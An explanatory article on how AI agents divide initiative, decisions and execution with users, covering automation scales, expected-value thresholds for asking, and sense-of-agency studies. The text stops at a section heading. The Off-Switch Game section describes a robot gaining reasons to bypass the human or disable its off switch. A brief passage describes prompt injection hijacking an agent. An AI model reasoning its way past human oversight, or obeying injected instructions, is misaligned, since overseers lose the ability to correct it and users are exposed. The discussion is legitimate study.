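# When an AI System Should Ask Permission and When It Should Act: Effects on the User's Experience

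## What is the difference between an AI that offers, asks and acts?

An AI agent is an AI system that can carry out actions, such as sending email or changing files, as well as answer questions. For most of the history of chatbots, a person typed first and the software replied. Agents can now read a person's inbox overnight, find a task that needs doing and do it, so their designers must decide when an agent should stay silent, when it should offer help or ask permission, and when it may act. Engineers who automated aircraft and industrial plants faced a similar problem decades ago. People who use AI at home or at work now face it too, often when a pop-up asks them to allow an action.

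In September 2026 OpenAI launched a line of personal agents called dots. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes the company's account of an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot noticed the missing invoice, prepared it and sent it after he approved. The story comes from launch publicity, so it doesn't show how often dots get such things right, but it does illustrate one of the designs OpenAI could have chosen.

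An assistant that waits to be asked would have done nothing until the tester asked whether he had billed everyone, even if it had every email it needed to spot the missing invoice. Such an assistant never interrupts, but it can't help with things a person has forgotten.

An assistant that offers would tell a freelance writer that a publication has had his article for three weeks and there is no invoice on file, then ask whether he would like it to draft one. This is an unrequested offer, which means help that the system proposes without being asked and the person may accept or decline. If he ignores it, he has lost only the few seconds it took to read.

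Now suppose the emails mention a $600 fee and, later, $150 for an extra sidebar. The assistant could ask whether the invoice should cover both. A clarifying question like this is about what the person wants, and the answer gives the assistant information but not permission to send the invoice. Once it knows the amount, it might send the invoice immediately or ask for approval first.

With an approval request, the assistant shows the user the finished invoice, including the amount and recipient, and asks whether to send it, as the tester's dot did.

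Or the assistant could send the invoice and tell him afterwards. He gets his money sooner and with less bother, but the publication may see a mistake before he does. If his requests didn't authorise the assistant to write to his clients, sending the invoice is overreach, even if it looks useful.

### Who starts, who decides and who carries it out

The five designs differ in three separate ways besides the amount of work the AI takes on. Initiative refers to who starts an exchange or a piece of work. The decision right is the authority to decide whether and how to take an action, regardless of who started it. Execution means carrying out the action, which in this case is sending.

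| Design | Who starts | Who decides on sending | Who sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait to be asked | Person | Person | Either |
| Offer | Assistant | Person | Either |
| Ask a clarifying question | Either | The question leaves this open | Usually the assistant |
| Seek approval | Either | Person | Assistant |
| Act and report | Either | Assistant | Assistant |

Starting a task, deciding on it and carrying it out often fall to different parties. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot notices, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The AI starts the work and carries it out, but the person decides. Conversely, a user who types "sort out my late payers" has started the work, but if the agent then picks which clients to chase and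 how firmly, the agent makes the decisions. An agent can also start something that only the person may finish, as when it points out that a password has leaked and leaves the user to change it.

The word "proactive", which companies like to use for their agents, describes how readily an agent takes initiative, not how much it decides for the user. An agent that often makes unprompted suggestions may leave every decision to the user, while one that only responds to requests may decide a great deal itself when given a vague instruction.

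The right to decide can also be split between the user and the assistant. A person who approves an invoice decides whether it goes out, but by then the assistant has usually chosen the wording and the due date, and decided whether to mention that payment is late. The person can refuse, but refusing takes effort, and a finished draft tends to look good enough. A clarifying question gives the person a say in the content but may leave the assistant to decide whether to send it. Designers who want the user to control both need the assistant to ask for clarification and for approval, and each request interrupts the user. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, proposed in the 1990s that a system should weigh the expected benefit of such interruptions against their drawbacks.

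### Older words for the same choice

In 1978 the MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles that included a scale of ten levels of automation. At level one the human does all the work before handing the job to the computer to implement. At level two the computer lists the options, at level three it suggests one, and at level four it selects an action, which the human may or may not take. At level five the computer carries out the action it selected if the human approves. At level six it tells the human about the action early enough for the human to stop it. From level seven upwards the computer does the whole job. It always tells the human what it did at level seven, only on request at level eight, and only if it decides the human should know at level nine. At level ten it also decides whether to do the job at all.

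Researchers who study cockpit automation describe the middle of that scale as either management by consent, where the system acts only if the person agrees, or management by exception, where it acts unless the person objects. An approval request for the invoice is management by consent. A notice that the invoice will go out at six o'clock unless the tester cancels it is management by exception, as is a phone installing an update overnight unless its owner postpones it.

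Consent and exception differ in what happens when the user doesn't respond. If the tester is on a plane and sees neither message, the invoice stays unsent under consent and goes out under exception. He formally holds a veto in both cases, but under exception it works only if the notice reaches him, he understands it and he has time to respond. An assistant that shows a ten-second countdown on a locked phone is, for most purposes, acting and then reporting.

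The 1978 scale has lasted because it made designers specify exactly where the human is involved. Its weakness is that it has only one dimension, so selecting, approving, carrying out and reporting all change together as the level rises, and initiative hardly appears before the top. That suited an undersea vehicle with an operator at the controls and a task already under way, but it fits less well with software that looks for tasks on its own.

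### Five roles for the user

A more recent scheme, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), is based on what the user still has to do. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers built it to operate without user involvement. The paper's main argument is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A highly capable agent can still have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a fairly weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job.

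In one comparison, the same agent gets the same request five times, with the same model, tools and computer, and only the user's role changes. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- **Operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises reports on request and offers to complete lines of code. It carries out its own suggestions only after the user approves them.
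- **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide the work. The user hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article the agent says so, and the user decides to skip it. The user can take over any part of the agent's work at any time.
- **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work but comes back for expertise and preferences, such as which strand of the literature deserves a closer look. The user can comment, pause the agent and ask it to redo a step, but may have no way to take the controls.
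- **Approver.** The user says beforehand which actions need approval, for instance anything behind a login screen. The agent displays its plan for information only, chooses its own datasets, and returns when it is stuck, needs credentials or is about to do something consequential.
- **Observer.** The agent does everything, including finding its way around obstacles. The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch.

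Feng and colleagues match the role to the task and don't treat roles later in the list as better. They recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the operator and collaborator roles for people who want to build a skill. The approver role suits jobs with many small decisions where a mistake does little harm. They doubt that the observer role is usually worth its risks, but make exceptions for closed test environments and for material so complex that a human's corrections would make the result worse.

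A user acts as a consultant when the agent asks a clarifying question and as an approver when it requests approval. Before writing the final report, an agent may ask a consultant what the report should achieve. An agent working with an approver has already picked a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks the user to confirm it. The consultant therefore helps shape the report, while the approver can only accept or reject the agent's choice. Feng and colleagues also worry that approvers will stop paying attention and approve every request, and they leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

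The scheme doesn't cover the forgotten invoice. It defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, so the work begins with the person at every level. An agent may make suggestions along the way, but no role describes someone whose agent came up with the task. Acting and reporting also doesn't fit neatly under "observer", because an observer's only input is switching the agent off, while most consumer products let people redirect or undo a task. The roles describe well who decides once work is under way, but who started it has to be described separately.

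The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning a level has a related problem. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user present, then adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent's score passes a threshold. The agent's level is determined by the least user involvement it needs to pass. But an agent can fail the first round either because it lacks the ability or because it has stopped to wait for permission that nobody is there to give. The score doesn't show which of these happened, even though the scheme depends on distinguishing capability from design. The evaluator has to work it out from the record of what the user did, which the procedure does require.

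### Feeling in control and being in control

A design can give a person the right to decide without making them feel in charge, and that feeling takes more than one form. Sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an action and its effects. Perceived autonomy is a person's rating of how freely they could choose the way a task was done, which differs from the agent's autonomy that Feng and colleagues grade. A tester who taps "approve" may well feel that he sent the invoice but still report that he had little say over its contents.

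A person has actual control over an outcome when their choices affect what happens, regardless of how responsible or active they feel. Someone who approves an invoice without reading it may feel fully responsible for sending it but not know that the amount is wrong. Someone else may have set a rule months ago that the assistant can't send an invoice above $1,000 until they have seen it. They may have forgotten the rule and feel they are doing nothing, but it still stops the assistant from sending those invoices unseen.

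Researchers can measure both feelings with a questionnaire, but to measure control they have to look at results, for instance by planting an error in the invoice and counting how many people catch it. A design could score well on the questionnaire even if few people catch the error.

### Dots and ChatGPT Wallet in late 2026

OpenAI's dots combine several of these designs and switch between them depending on the action. Between conversations, a dot uses read-only tools to look through the apps its user has connected, which OpenAI calls proactive research (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*). It can read a mailbox but can't change anything in it, so at this stage it has the initiative but very little power to act. The user mostly notices a stream of unrequested offers. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a long-time sceptic of such agents, describes setting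 up a dot and receiving, with no further input, notifications about things it had flagged. Ortiz found the effect "honestly amazing", though this is a single journalist's favourable experience.

Other controls apply to anything a dot does beyond reading. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that users choose what the dot can do on its own, can review its work and can pause it at any time. They can set their preferences through Custom Rules, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). These are a form of standing rule, an instruction set in advance about which kinds of action the system may take, must ask about or must never take. The same page lists a separate check before a dot acts. In the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions, according to Claude Code Docs' *Configure permissions*.

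The website settings for ChatGPT dots show how finely a product can divide decisions between the user and the AI. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) checked these settings against OpenAI's help pages on December 3. Under "Always ask", the dot needs approval before it opens each new site, and OpenAI advises against the "Always allow" setting. Signing in with a saved password also requires the user's approval. OpenAI says it designed dots to ask before making a payment or a booking. For the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, the user has to take over and complete the action personally.

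Approval can cover more than the user had in mind. Xcelcor points out that after an approved login the dot stays signed in until the session expires, so a single approval extends to later visits. A web page or email may also contain hidden instructions meant to trick the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. OpenAI says its defences reduce that risk but don't eliminate it. If an attack succeeds, the user has approved the login but a stranger has influenced what the agent does next. An activity view, added on December 2, lets users who check it monitor background tasks and stop or redirect them.

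Purchases get the strictest treatment. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13 for Pro subscribers in the United States and extended to Plus subscribers there on December 2, lets a dot buy things without seeing the user's card details. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed, and only after that can the payment network issue a token to use in place of the card number. This is a fairly pure form of management by consent, and the check makes accidental approval harder. Approving a purchase still doesn't guarantee that it will go through, because some shops block AI agents and a fraud system may decline or cancel the purchase.

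*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to let users pre-approve purchases within limits on spending, category or time period, so that the agent doesn't have to ask every time. The user would approve a class of purchases once, and the agent would choose the individual ones. A $200 monthly limit for groceries, for example, would cap how much the agent could misspend in a month, but the agent could still buy brands the user doesn't like.

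## How can a designer work out whether asking is worth the interruption?

A monthly grocery limit spares the user repeated approval requests, but whoever sets a sensible limit has to judge which requests are worth making. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz treated that judgement as a calculation. The system estimates how likely the user is to want something done, works out the expected value of doing nothing, asking and acting, and picks the option with the highest value. Several 2026 papers on AI agents still build on this model.

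### LookOut, a calendar assistant

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that ran alongside Microsoft's email and calendar software, Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or schedule an appointment. If the probability was low, it did nothing, though the user could still start it by clicking an icon. If the probability was moderate, it asked whether the user wanted an appointment. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in its best guess at the details, which the user could edit before saving.

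LookOut's question was an unrequested offer, but the same calculation covers an approval request for a finished invoice.

The probability came from a text classifier, a program that sorts messages by their wording. The classifier learned from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar, and kept learning from each user. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as another relevant example.

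Horvitz also recorded how long several people spent on a message before they opened the calendar. They waited longer with longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offer according to the message's length. Other features made wrong guesses less disruptive. When LookOut couldn't identify a specific time, it showed the most likely week. When the user ignored a question, it apologised and disappeared. Users could set the probabilities at which it asked and acted, or the values it used to calculate them. Horvitz argues for a way of designing software, and his user data concern timing, so the paper doesn't show how much better off people were with LookOut than without it.

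### Clippy

By then Microsoft had already released a much better-known assistant, the Office Assistant in Office 97, whose default character was an animated paperclip that people called Clippy. If someone typed an address followed by "Dear", Clippy popped up and offered to help with the letter, whether that person was a beginner or had written hundreds of letters.

Clippy's failure may not count against the expected-value approach, even though Clippy drew on research by Horvitz's group. According to *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz's page about that research, Office used the group's probability models only when a user asked for help. A fairly simple set of rules determined when the character would appear with a tip. The researchers had worried that this would distract people, and their own prototype had a slider that let users choose to be interrupted less or more by its pop-ups. Horvitz has an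 interest in giving this account, and since Office 97 shipped without the researchers' version, nobody knows whether users would have liked it.

The dislike of Clippy is well documented. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* reports on an undergraduate thesis by Luke Swartz, a Stanford student who interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different characters. Swartz called Clippy "almost a textbook case of what not to do" in designing such an assistant. *More about learning from the past*, a Microsoft insider's recollection, concedes that almost all reviewers panned Clippy, but adds that the company kept getting letters from people who loved it. When Microsoft (2001) turned Clippy off by default in Office XP, the official reason, given by a product manager, was that the software had become so easy to use that nobody needed it.

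### The two thresholds

In the earlier example, a freelance writer's assistant has prepared an invoice, and p is the probability that the writer wants it sent. Using invented values, sending a wanted invoice gains 10 points, sending an unwanted one loses 30, asking loses 2 because it takes the writer's attention, and doing nothing scores 0. We assume for now that the writer always gives the right answer when asked.

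- **Do nothing:** 0
- **Ask:** 10p − 2. He approves the invoice if he wants it sent and stops it if he doesn't, and he pays for the interruption either way.
- **Act:** 10p − 30(1 − p). The assistant gets the benefit when it is right and the loss when it is wrong.

Asking is better than doing nothing when 10p is greater than 2, which means p is above 0.20. Acting and asking have the same expected benefit, 10p, so the choice between them depends only on whether the expected harm from mistakes is greater than the harm from the interruption. Acting is better when 30(1 − p) is less than 2, which means p is above about 0.93.

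| Probability he wants it sent | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −1 | −26 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | 0 | 3 | −10 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0 | 7 | 6 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0 | 7.5 | 8 | Act |

In general, the lower threshold is the burden of asking divided by the gain from a wanted action. The upper threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the burden of asking to the loss from an unwanted action. The upper threshold doesn't depend on the gain, so the writer's need for the money, however great, is no reason to skip the approval request, provided he answers in time.

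If the assistant couldn't ask, it would do best to send the invoice only when p is above 0.75, the point at which 10p equals 30(1 − p). When p is between 0.20 and 0.75, asking lets the assistant send invoices it would otherwise have held back. When p is between 0.75 and 0.93, asking lets it catch mistakes that would otherwise have gone out.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on other work, so the system should be surer before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the system can act when it is less sure. The harm from asking also varies. If the writer is on stage giving a talk and a question would do more than 7.5 points of harm, asking is not the best choice at any probability.

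Reducing the harm from mistakes can have a larger effect than improving the assistant's predictions. Suppose the writer's email program holds outgoing messages for an hour, and cancelling an unwanted invoice in that time reduces his loss from 30 points to 4. Acting is then better than asking when 4(1 − p) is less than 2, which means p is above 0.50. The assistant can reasonably send many more invoices without asking, even though it is no better at predicting what he wants. If he doesn't notice the mistake within the hour, the loss is still 30.

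*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends the same reasoning to any number of options. On a graph with p along the bottom, each option's expected value is a straight line. The best option at any value of p is the one with the highest line, and the thresholds are the values of p where the highest line changes. The paper doesn't assume that asking, assisting and acting fall in a natural order from less autonomy to more. In the invoice example, asking lies between doing nothing and acting only because of the numbers used. With other numbers, its line may never be the highest.

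### When the person misses mistakes

The writer won't always give the right answer. Suppose he catches a share c of the unwanted invoices when the assistant asks, and still approves every wanted one. Asking is then worth 10p − 30(1 − p)(1 − c) − 2. It prevents only the mistakes he catches, so acting is better than asking when 30(1 − p)c is less than 2.

Suppose he catches only 13.6% of unwanted invoices, which is low but realistic. Acting then beats asking above p = 0.51, while asking doesn't beat doing nothing until about p = 0.78. By then, acting is better than both, so asking is never the best choice. The assistant should do nothing below p = 0.75 and send the invoice above it. With the other values unchanged, asking is only ever worthwhile if he catches more than about 27% of unwanted invoices.

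A designer who assumes the approver is careful can therefore do real damage. At p = 0.50, asking is worth 3 points in the earlier table, but with a 13.6% catch rate it loses almost 10, because the writer approves most of the invoices he didn't want. When the approver is inattentive and p = 0.50, the assistant should leave the invoice unsent rather than send it without asking. The designer could also raise c by making mistakes easier to spot, such as by putting the amount and recipient in large type.

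### The Off-Switch Game

So far, the designer has done the calculating. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask in *The Off-Switch Game* when a machine that does its own calculating would have a reason to let a person overrule it. They worried that advanced AI systems might disable their own off switches, because a system can't achieve its goal once someone has switched it off.

"The Off-Switch Game" describes a robot that aims to do what is good for the human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Proposing and waiting is, in effect, an approval request.

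If p = 0.9 for the invoice in this game, sending it immediately has an expected value of 9 − 3 = 6. If the assistant instead defers to a writer who always decides correctly, the expected value rises to 9, because he approves the wanted invoices and stops the unwanted ones. Subtracting 2 points for the interruption leaves 7, so asking is still better than sending immediately.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human decides rationally and asking has no downside, deferring to the human is never worse than the robot's best alternative. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The human's answer tells the robot which it is, and reliable information is worth having before any decision if getting it has no downside.

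The gain from deferring depends on how uncertain the robot is. At p = 1 there are no mistakes for the writer to catch, so deferring adds nothing. If the robot is certain and also believes that the human sometimes errs, it expects that deferring can only make matters worse, which gives it a reason to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should build machines that are uncertain about their objectives, because overconfident machines are hard to correct. They also warn that too much uncertainty makes a machine ineffective. In their simulations, this loss was sharper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

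Human error can cancel the gain as well. With the 13.6% catch rate, deferring at p = 0.9 is worth about 6.4, only slightly more than the 6 from acting. If the writer also turns down one wanted invoice in twenty, the value falls to just under 6, so deferring is slightly worse than acting even before counting the interruption. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler can't judge, so showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

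The paper's model of error doesn't fit tired users well, though. It assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake, but someone who clicks "approve" out of habit may let a serious mistake through as easily as a trivial one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops that assumption, solves the game for any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

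*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) observes that a robot has less incentive to defer to a person if it is too certain of what they want and knows they are irrational. But in a real product, the machine would also have to estimate how unreliable the person is. If it underrated its user, it would skip requests it ought to make, and the user would have fewer chances to correct it. The original game also treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if there were other sources, the robot might do better by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

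### Estimating the numbers for AI agents

LookOut needed a classifier trained for one task, but a language model can try to estimate what the user wants from almost any request. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses these estimates to decide when to ask a clarifying question. The model first assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each possible question, it then simulates the likely answers, revises its probabilities after each one, and works out how good its best action would be. The question's value is the average improvement over acting immediately. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts.

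Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One test combined guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.05 points per question, the method running on Gemini scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.20, the method scored −0.96, below the 0 from never asking. An agent with accurate estimates wouldn't, on average, lose points by asking, so this result suggests that the model's estimates of its questions' value were too high.

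Poor calibration may be part of the trouble. A system is well calibrated if, for example, things it considers 90% likely turn out to be true about 90% of the time. The models were reasonably calibrated when guessing animals but less so in medical diagnosis, where a mistake would matter more. The researchers also chose the penalty for each question themselves and kept it the same throughout a conversation, although a tenth question probably irritates people more than a first.

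Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, try to measure how much attention questions take from the user. A separate language model scores each question as at least one unit of attention, and up to three if it is hard to read or not worth asking. To check the scores, two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations that had equal numbers of questions. Leaving out ties, they found the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time. Pointless questions accounted for most of the difference, and the length of the questions for little of it. However, the annotators were reading transcripts and were not being interrupted in their own work.

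Zhang and colleagues used this measure to compare eight models on customer-service tasks, with another model playing the customer. Limiting agents to three questions reduced the measured demand on the customer's attention by 36% and lowered the task score by 2.8 points out of 100. A limit of one question reduced the demand by 73% and the score by 7.1 points. The agents kept 86–94% of their total score under limits of one to three questions, but they could earn much of that score without asking anything. They kept only 49–80% of the points that asking had added.

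In these results, questions beyond the third added about two points for each unit of attention they used, so a user who would give up more than two points to save one unit is better off with the limit. A user who cares more about the result is better off letting the agent ask freely. The right number of questions also depends on the model. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Zhang and colleagues think agents that ask well should be allowed more questions.

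Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the method from Dong and colleagues, but it did not reduce the demand on users' attention at all. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced it by 16%. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because Zhang and colleagues' version weighed the burden of a question against how much it would reveal about the user's needs, while the original weighs it against how much the answer would improve the outcome. A very informative answer can still leave the best action unchanged. Even so, an agent's own estimate of a question's value may not keep its questions in check, and a fixed limit did so more reliably.

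An agent can sometimes find the answer without interrupting anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how many searches should fail before an agent asks a person who isn't always available. In the paper's example, the agent should ask immediately if the fee for asking is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the fee is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. After asking, it may still be worth searching while the agent waits, since finding the answer saves the person from having to reply.

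Most of these calculations treat a question as equally useful whenever the assistant asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) argues that existing theories imply the value of clarification should change during a long task, but that earlier work hadn't measured by how much. For example, asking which client to bill is more useful before the assistant has written the invoice than after.

### What the calculation leaves out

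The thresholds are reliable only if the assistant's estimate of p is accurate. Suppose it puts p at 0.95 for a group of invoices when the true figure is 0.80. It sends them without asking, expecting 8 points each, but gets only 2, when asking would have earned 6. An overconfident assistant will make this mistake most often on actions it doesn't ask about, so the user's replies to its questions won't reveal the problem. A designer also has to check some of the actions the assistant took without asking.

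The calculation also counts every question as a nuisance, though people sometimes value making a decision for its own sake. If being consulted is worth 2 points to the writer, that cancels out the points subtracted for the interruption, and asking scores higher than acting unless the agent is certain. Other users would much rather be left alone. Dong and colleagues accept that their formula shouldn't settle the matter by itself, and say that users should be able to decline a question or tell the agent to proceed without an answer.

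Even when every cost is visible, performance scores may not reflect how users feel about an arrangement. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles and $3 to spend on each. The money fell by 1 cent a second and by another 5 cents for each move the AI made. In one version, people pressed a button to get help. In the other, help arrived after a period of inactivity that they had chosen beforehand. Performance was similar, but people thought better of the AI in the version with the timer, even when they finished with little money left.

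The user's own gains and losses also leave out other people the action affects. If an assistant moves a meeting by mistake, the user might lose 4 points by moving it back. Counting only that loss, the assistant should act without asking whenever p is above 0.50. But if four colleagues have already rearranged their day and lose a combined 26 points, the full loss is 30 and the threshold goes back up to 0.93. Asking the user may not protect the colleagues either, because the user can approve a time that suits nobody else.

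## Do people feel more in control when they keep the decision?

If the freelance writer values being consulted for its own sake, his assistant has a reason to ask even when it is almost sure of the answer. The 2 points in that example were not based on evidence, but researchers have looked for this benefit in flight simulators, joystick games, robot arms and, most recently, an office assistant. People usually feel less in control as a machine takes over more of a task, though there are large exceptions. The one experiment that changed only whether an assistant asked for confirmation found hardly any difference.

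### Ratings and intentional binding

The simplest way to measure sense of agency is to ask people after a task to rate how much control they felt they had, for instance from 1 to 7. These ratings are easy to collect, but they can easily be biased. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) point out in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate them differently even if they felt the same in all of them.

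The main alternative to asking people about control is to measure intentional binding, the tendency to judge the gap between an action and its effect as shorter when one caused the effect deliberately. In the original procedure, a participant watches a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds. In some rounds she presses a key whenever she likes and reports where the hand was when she pressed it. In others she hears a tone that she didn't cause and reports where the hand was when it sounded. Then the researchers make her key press produce a tone a quarter of a second later. She now tends to place the key press a little later than before and the tone a little earlier. If she places the press 15 milliseconds later and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier, she judges the gap to be 190 milliseconds instead of 250. Many later experiments skip the clock and ask people to estimate the gap directly.

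Researchers took this shrinkage as a sign of agency because early experiments didn't find it with involuntary movements. In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) recommend binding for research on computers because it measures degrees of agency and suits events that follow each other within a second, but they say it may not suit tasks on much longer timescales. An agent that spends twenty minutes chasing invoices is far outside the range in which binding is usually measured.

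Researchers dispute whether binding measures agency at all. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* (2012) reports results that cast doubt on the popular explanation that binding comes from the brain's prediction of what a movement will cause. Controlling when something happens may be enough to produce binding. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) goes further, arguing that the early work on involuntary movements had flawed methods and that newer studies find comparable binding when nobody intended the action or its effect. According to *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* (2024), a body of research now attributes binding to causation, not intention. On this view, people perceive any two events as closer together in time if they think one caused the other. Binding would then show that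 the participant connects the key press with the tone, but not that she feels in control of either.

### An autopilot at four levels

Most later work starts from an experiment by Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft heading for a collision with another plane. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, describe the three steps needed to avoid the collision: choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it. Participants then learned whether the manoeuvre had worked. With each increase in automation, the computer took over one more step.

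| Level | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and implementation | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

As automation increased, people reported a weaker feeling of having caused the manoeuvre. Binding also weakened, and Berberian and colleagues found that the two measures were related.

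The third level resembles an approval request. The computer chooses and enters the heading, and the person only presses a button, much as the writer only taps "approve" under a finished invoice. The match isn't exact, because the button was the last step of the manoeuvre and not a request for permission. Still, the results suggest that people feel less like the cause of the outcome when they only press the button than when they do all three steps.

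The computer always took over the choice of heading first. No level let the person choose the heading and leave the rest to the computer, although that is what people do when they give an assistant a clear instruction. The experiment therefore can't show how much agency people would have kept if they had given up only the manual work.

### When help makes people feel more in control

Ueda and colleagues found that people can still feel in control when a good deal of a task is automated. They ran two experiments, each with 30 people. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a white bar that slid unpredictably from side to side. The computer reduced their errors by a fixed percentage. At 33% automation, a cursor that would have been 30 pixels off centre appeared about 20 pixels off. At full automation, the cursor followed the target perfectly and the joystick did nothing.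 After each trial, people rated their control and their performance from 1 to 7.

People felt more in control at 33% automation than with no help. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, their ratings of control didn't differ reliably from those with no help. They felt less in control only at 95% and at full automation. Their ratings of their own performance kept rising as the computer did more. In other conditions the computer made the errors larger, and people felt less in control when it increased them by 66% than when it didn't change them.

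In an experiment by Ueda and colleagues, people moving a cursor felt about as much in control at 90% automation, when only a tenth of their error reached the screen, as when they did everything themselves. They seem to have taken credit for the computer's accuracy. The researchers hadn't told them about the automation, and they had to keep moving the cursor because it vanished if they stopped for more than a second. Secrecy probably isn't the whole explanation, because Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt more in control with help they knew about.

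The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes a similar result from a game in which people moved a dot and the computer ignored only their wrong commands. When a delay made the game very hard, players felt more in control with this help than when the computer obeyed every command. Wen and colleagues' explanation is that people feel a strong sense of agency when they get the result they intended, even if the movements along the way don't match what they did.

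The joystick and autopilot results may differ because of who chose the goal. The joystick players knew where the cursor should go and wanted it there, so the computer helped them towards their own goal. The autopilot chose the heading itself. No experiment here varied who chose the goal separately from how much the computer helped, so this explanation is a guess.

Ueda and colleagues suggest that letting operators contribute a little may be enough to maintain their sense of agency, but it may not increase their actual control. Wen and colleagues describe a driving study in which an automated car's reminders got people to hold the wheel and look at the road, yet they still failed to stop the car from hitting an object. A small, regular task doesn't necessarily keep people attentive.

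### Help that is sometimes wrong

In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) tested how an assistance system's reliability affects people's sense of agency. They analysed data from 34 people who watched a cloud of moving dots and pressed a left or right arrow key to avoid it. People chose the arrow themselves on some trials and had to press the one the computer chose on others. The computer was less accurate than the participants, about as accurate, or more accurate, and on half the trials it displayed its confidence as a number. A tone followed each key press, and people estimated the delay. The researchers didn't ask people to rate their control because answering might have influenced their opinions of the system.

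Binding was strongest with the least reliable system, where people underestimated the delay by 159 milliseconds on average, compared with 127 for the most reliable one. The effect of reliability appeared only when the system displayed its confidence. Vantrepotte and colleagues think people put more effort into the task when they can see that the help is poor, and that binding reflects this effort.

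Other results are hard to interpret as feelings of control. When the system didn't display its confidence, binding was stronger if the computer chose (156 milliseconds) than if the person did (121). If binding measures agency, people felt more of it when they had no choice and no explanation, which conflicts with the autopilot experiment and adds to the doubts about binding. Satisfaction ratings were much easier to interpret, averaging 74 with the most reliable system and 39 with the least reliable, so designers shouldn't make an assistant less reliable to strengthen binding.

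Vantrepotte and colleagues also cite an experiment by Le Goff and colleagues in which a system told people what it was about to do. The announcements improved people's sense of agency, their performance and their acceptance of the system. An assistant that says "I'm about to send the invoice to your editor" might therefore give the writer some of the feeling of control without asking him a question.

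### Robot arms and household robots

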